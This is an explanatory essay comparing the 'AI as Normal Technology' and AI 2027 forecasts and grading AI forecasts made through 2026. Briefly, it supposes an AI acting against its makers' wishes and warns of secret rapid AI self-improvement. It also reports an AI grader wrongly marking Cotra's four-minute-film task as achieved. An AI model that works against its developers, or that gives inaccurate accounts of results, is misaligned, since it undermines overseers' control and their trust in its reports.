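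In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labour market but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. They replied in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that their case about misuse had never relied on slow adoption, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Safety therefore depends on whether a new AI ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

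"AI as Normal Technology" opposes trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no similar physical bottleneck, and rival states can match the best models within months. The paper instead favors strengthening the things that AI might be used to attack.

### The joint statement

The two camps have argued in public since before either forecast appeared. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought Kokotajlo and Narayanan together on a podcast to look for common ground. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) has a section on why a middle ground between their view and AI 2027 is hard to find.

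Two months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, published a statement of what the two sides agreed on about the next few years, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini had drafted it after a workshop in July 2025, where people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

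Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology before "strong AGI". They used this term for AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they can, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came soon. If someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

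AI 2027 forecasts that companies will build strong AGI by automating their own research. But Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can acquire such abilities only through long experience of real work, which would limit how fast it improves. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, though they think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run.

Parts of the statement are already out of date. All five authors expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Kokotajlo now gives more than a 50% chance to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. AI also produced a proof of a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, so if mathematics counts as science, both camps were too cautious about scientific discovery.

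Their agreement on policy has lasted better. Both sides said nobody had solved how to align AI with human values, and current AI should not control critical systems on its own. Both wanted independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and both thought rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic.

### When the AI company is its own customer

Defenders of AI 2027 mainly reply that an intelligence explosion does not depend on the public adopting AI. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, without selling it or waiting for a regulator. AI's share of Anthropic's research work has grown rapidly, which shows how fast a company can adopt its own models.

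Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the resulting AI would still lack real-world experience, and that its products would still be slowed at every later stage. This is a good answer about the economy, but it is much less reassuring about danger. Their own point about attackers also applies to an AI acting against its makers' wishes, since it would not need hospitals and law firms to adopt it first.

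They also have another defence, which is to refuse to give AI that much power. Narayanan thinks a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be a catastrophe for democracy and human dignity, even if the AI were aligned, and that people should prevent it through politics. But this is a recommendation to governments rather than a forecast that they will act in time.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that AI could have gradual effects and still be unlike earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. In the Substack version, the writer grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human.

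The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. If a model lacks some skill, theahura argues, a company can pay people to record themselves using it and train the next model on the recordings. This probably works for many skills, though a recording may not capture the judgement behind an expert's decision. The argument also leaves out timing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may eventually automate most cognitive work, so the two sides could expect the same outcome and still disagree by decades about when it will happen.

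The results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the sceptics' view. In July Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect unrelated fields, with a few exceptions in narrow areas such as Erdős's problems. He called creativity the clearest case of a task that nobody can check automatically. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check such a proof, so the result fits his view that AI is best at checkable tasks. But finding the proof took creativity, so in mathematics at least, checkable results seem to have been enough for AI to learn to be creative.

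### Dan Williams on direction and speed

The philosopher Dan Williams comes closest to granting both sides their best points. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, attributes three claims to what he calls the "superintelligence perspective":

1. Within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress.
2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
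3. Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, instead of taking decades as electricity did.

Each claim includes a direction, a speed and a scale. Williams leans towards "responsible AI scepticism", which accepts what AI can already do and doesn't assume that human thought depends on something a machine could never copy. He counts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among these sceptics, who expect self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be weaker and more uneven, and social change to be more gradual.

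One of his general reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability. How much doubt this justifies depends on how low that probability is. Suppose the evidence so far is 100 times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. Someone who started at one in 1,000 should now give the forecast a probability of about 9%, while someone who started at one in 100 should give it about 50%. No historical record is good enough to determine which starting point is right.

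Starting from low probabilities has also led forecasters to underestimate AI progress. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

He concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the best of them count only against the speed and scale of the three claims, not their direction. Newport would disagree, since he denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can create a superintelligence at all. But Newport's position has become harder to defend as AI takes over more of the research, and Williams is right that a sceptic who disputes only the speed still has to take the danger seriously. A transformation that takes 20 years instead of two gives people more time to prepare, but the extra time helps only if they use it.

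### Attention and power

Some critics care less about whether the forecasts are accurate than about whom they benefit. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is one of them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), he argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers managed by algorithms and content moderators traumatised by what they have to watch. He also argues that this talk gives AI companies power, because executives who warn of a catastrophe present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, and because nobody asks whether the companies should be building superintelligence if it is seen as inevitable.

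None of this shows that the forecasts are false. O'Sullivan says that his proposals, such as citizens' assemblies and public ownership of computing power, don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

The evidence for the claim about attention is mixed. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The experiments don't show what happens to research money or legislators' time, which matter more to O'Sullivan's argument. His main American example, the executive order on AI safety, is weak because President Trump had revoked the order eleven months before the essay appeared.

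O'Sullivan's criticism fits Altman and Musk better than it fits the safety writers he groups with them. The AI Futures Project and Christiano want companies to stop or slow down, which would make little sense if they thought superintelligence was inevitable. O'Sullivan also makes the familiar complaint that forecasters always say human-level AI is five to 20 years away, which doesn't describe a forecast for 2027.

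The label "normal" also has political effects, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge when they call it a prescription as well as a prediction. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, Watters (2026) rejects the word on political grounds. A company could quote it to argue against strict regulation. But a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws about existing harms such as deepfakes.

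In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize forecasters for treating AGI like an alchemist's solvent that can dissolve any human institution it touches. If institutions are more resilient than that, Williams's third claim is wrong even if the first two are right.

### Observations that would tell the forecasts apart

Much of the news about AI is poor evidence for either side. Both sides expected AI to reach expert scores on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be surprised if in 2029 AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris, or most people still had jobs. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 made readers more sympathetic to its thesis, because the thesis never depended on one model.

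Narayanan and Kapoor describe their worldview as almost tautological, and a forecast that no new model can contradict is hard to test. The joint statement makes testing easier because it commits both sides to different expectations.

| What to watch | AI 2027's authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after AI takes over AI research completely | Speeds up dramatically | Runs into limits such as a lack of real-world data |
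| How AI masters an unfamiliar job | It arrives from the laboratory able to learn the job as well as a top human | It improves slowly, through use in that job |
| When AI stops making mistakes no competent person would make | Plausibly by 2030, probably by 2035 | Much later |
| Jobs in which people outperform the best AI | Few or none after strong AGI, which more likely than not arrives by 2035 | Many, until at least 2075 |

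The question in the first row could be answered earliest, by how fast a company's models improve in the year after it stops needing human researchers. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic does not answer it, because both sides expected some acceleration while people still did part of the research. If the models improved no faster than before, AI 2027 would be wrong about the mechanism as well as the date. If they improved several times faster and quickly became good at work they had not trained on, that would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view, even if unemployment had hardly changed.

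According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period ends this month. In July he still thought AI was much better at working with people than at replacing them, and said an agent could have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and being safe to use where mistakes are costly. An agent with all three would be strong evidence against his view, and outsiders could test it without access to a company's secrets.

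## How the forecasts have scored so far

Most forecasts that AI will surpass people are for dates that have not arrived, so nobody can grade them yet. But forecasters have also made many smaller predictions, about test scores, revenue and particular tasks, and enough of these can now be checked to compare one group of forecasters with another. Forecasters before 2000 mostly expected AI too soon, while recent forecasters have more often underestimated its progress.

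### Todd's review of 18 months

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared AI forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He had joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in August 2025, so he could also grade his own answers. He gives these forecasts and outcomes.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
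| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most people: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

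On the first two tests, Todd expected more progress than most of the panel, but his forecasts were still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd assumes that what they promise in six months will take six to 18 months.

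Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. Under the rule, the forecast has until September 2026 to come true. AI was writing over 80% of the code at Anthropic in May 2026, so the forecast was wrong about the date, but not by years.

The rule is much less useful for distant events. If the 20 months Musk allowed in his missed forecast for the end of 2025 can also triple, his deadline moves to spring 2029, and the deadline for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 moves to early 2031. The 18 months in Todd's review are too short to show whether long forecasts slip by the same factor. The review is a reason to take company leaders' forecasts for the next year seriously, but it hardly tests their forecasts about superintelligence.

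Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. First, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Second, he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 32% in two years, but someone who expects it to rise two percentage points every six months would forecast 10%.

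The first mistake is a reason for caution about the ranking. If most people misjudged the same trend, their misses on mathematics, programming and time horizons are largely one error. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same answers might have put superforecasters first and company leaders last.

Revenue is better evidence, because customers have to decide that a model is worth paying for. Even AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Overall, though, measurable progress has run at about 75% of the scenario's pace, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

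### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines an earlier contest that covers a longer period. In that contest, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

Four of the 38 questions were about how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

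| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

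### Scoring the 2.3% forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a forecast was from the outcome. It is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* uses the Brier score to compare language models with people.

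| Forecast of Olympiad gold | Score, given that AI won gold | Score if AI had not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| 8.6% (experts) | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 | 0.007 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

On this question, a forecast of 50% would have scored far better than either group's. But someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, while a good forecaster who often says 2.3% will sometimes score 0.955 and can still have an excellent average. If superforecasters gave 2.3% to a hundred unrelated events and two of them happened, their average score would be (2 × 0.955 + 98 × 0.0005) ÷ 100, or about 0.02.

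The superforecasters gave low odds to all four AI outcomes, averaging 9.7% against the experts' 24.6%. This is the main evidence against the superforecasters, but it is weaker than four separate misses would be, because the same advance in language models drove all four scores.

### Millennium problems 28 years early

The forecasts have been most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked 1,580 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. Respondents in 2023 had said 27 years, or 2050, so the later forecast moved slightly in the wrong direction.

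An AI solved one 21 months later. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which proves that a smooth solution to the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. It also published a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result the same day. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) adds that AI proofs now cover the generalized version too. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a proof whose date nobody could estimate.

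A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of the event by 2026. Someone who gives it the same chance every year and reaches 50% in 2054 gives it about 4% by September 2026. More recent forecasts were hardly better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median forecast of 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, gave 7% for a solution by December 2027.

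Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success shows that anyone who expected the trend in mathematics to continue could have reached the same view, though one correct forecast does not make him a reliable forecaster.

### People who expected fast progress

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, began a survey asking people to make forecasts for 2025. Its 421 respondents were a very different group. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median answers with the results.

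| Test | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, where 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

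This is a good record, though some of it was easy to predict. OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% within days of the survey's opening, so people who answered afterwards had much less of the rise left to predict. The same forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about test scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in yearly revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

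Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421. She had overestimated nearly every test score for 2025 and forecast $17 billion in revenue. For 2026 she chose tasks closer to ordinary life. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she listed five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She checked these forecasts there on 13 August 2026.

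| Field | Given 80% | By August | Given 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | Not done |
| Organising | Run a child's birthday party | Unclear | Run a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film good enough for a festival | Not done |
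| Making games | A passable visual novel | Probably done | A game as good as two admired ones | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her odds imply five successes by December (four from the first list and one from the second), or about three by mid-August at an even pace. AI had clearly achieved two by then, or four if the visual novel and the mathematics paper count. Whether AI was ahead of her forecast therefore depends on those two doubtful cases. The paper is doubtful because people told her that AI could prove the theorems but not explain them well enough to publish.

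She used two AI models, Fable and Sol, for much of the grading. Fable first graded the four-minute film as something AI had already made, but when she asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. This is a small reason for caution as more people use AI to grade forecasts about AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is the longest of these attempts and follows AI year by year from 2022. He was right about chip controls and step-by-step reasoning, but he expected AI assistants to mature in 2026, later than they did. He also expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. His worst error was predicting that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into separate ideological territories,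 which has not happened.

Few of the scenario's claims came with probabilities, so it has no Brier score. Its reputation also partly reflects luck, because an equally careful scenario that failed would have few readers today. One famous success is therefore weaker evidence of skill than results from a panel where everyone's answers count.

### One hit in five

Taken alone, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) suggests that AI forecasters promise too much. As of 4 September, it had settled five of its 11 forecasts. Four had missed: Hinton on radiologists, Amodei on code, Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce that year. The fifth correctly predicted gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which forecasters in the 2022 tournament had considered very unlikely.

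The site logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions. People mostly notice forecasts for being bold, so a collection of loud ones contains few cautious estimates. Todd's panels, by contrast, include answers from people reporters would not have quoted.

Deadlines matter even more. Under a rule of the form "X by year Y", an event that comes three months late counts as a miss, just as if it had never come, as happened with Amodei's forecast, while an event that comes ten years early counts as a hit. The experts who gave a 60% chance of a Millennium problem being solved by 2040 would get credit under such a rule, though their forecast was far too slow. This grading can catch people who expect too much but not those who expect too little, which is the error Todd found most often.

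Nobody can mark a forecast as missed before its deadline, so the early misses come from people with the shortest timelines. Of the six forecasts still open in September, the site rated three as on track.

The site's rules can also lead it to grade a claim the forecaster didn't make. Hinton's radiology forecast was about what AI could do, but the site grades him by whether hospitals employed fewer radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The site credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with a hit on the Olympiad prediction because of a bet with Paul Christiano, but Yudkowsky had only put the chance above 16%, while Christiano put it below 8%. So Yudkowsky was less wrong than Christiano without having predicted the result. At 16%, his Brier score is 0.71.

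Five forecasts are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, since one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The site's misses are consistent with Todd's results, because the boldest forecasts were too early while the typical estimate was too late.

### Good test scores and human-level ability

AI's test scores in mathematics carried over to real work, though critics often say that such scores do not. FrontierMath contains problems whose answers are already known, and Todd had expected a wider gap between solving those and having new ideas. Within months of approaching a perfect score, AI was proving theorems that people had failed to prove for decades.

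The pattern may not hold for work that is harder to check than a proof. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A high score on RE-Bench therefore does not show that AI can take over the research. Cotra warns that she chose her own tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She considers the wedding task the furthest from success, and it requires months of dealing with caterers and guests, with no answer key.

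The mathematics results also upset the order that researchers expected in the 2023 survey, which put HLMI slightly before the solution of a famous open problem. Taken literally, that order implies that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would already do everything better than people, including folding laundry. The AI systems that produced the early proofs can't do that, so the proofs are poor evidence that HLMI will be equally early. A forecast of when AI will surpass people at everything depends on the ability that takes longest to arrive, and the tests used to score forecasters so far mostly measure abilities that arrive sooner.

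Accuracy so far also doesn't show whose long-range forecast to believe. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the 2025 results about equally well. Some people with long timelines, such as Ege Erdil, expect test scores to rise quickly but think this means little. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had no clear connection with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Cotra did not think she should raise her odds of the most extreme outcomes just because the easier tasks had come sooner. In January she gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research during 2026 and 5% to AI that beats the top human expert in every field. With less than four weeks of the year left, neither has visibly happened.

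A more direct test will come in 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%.
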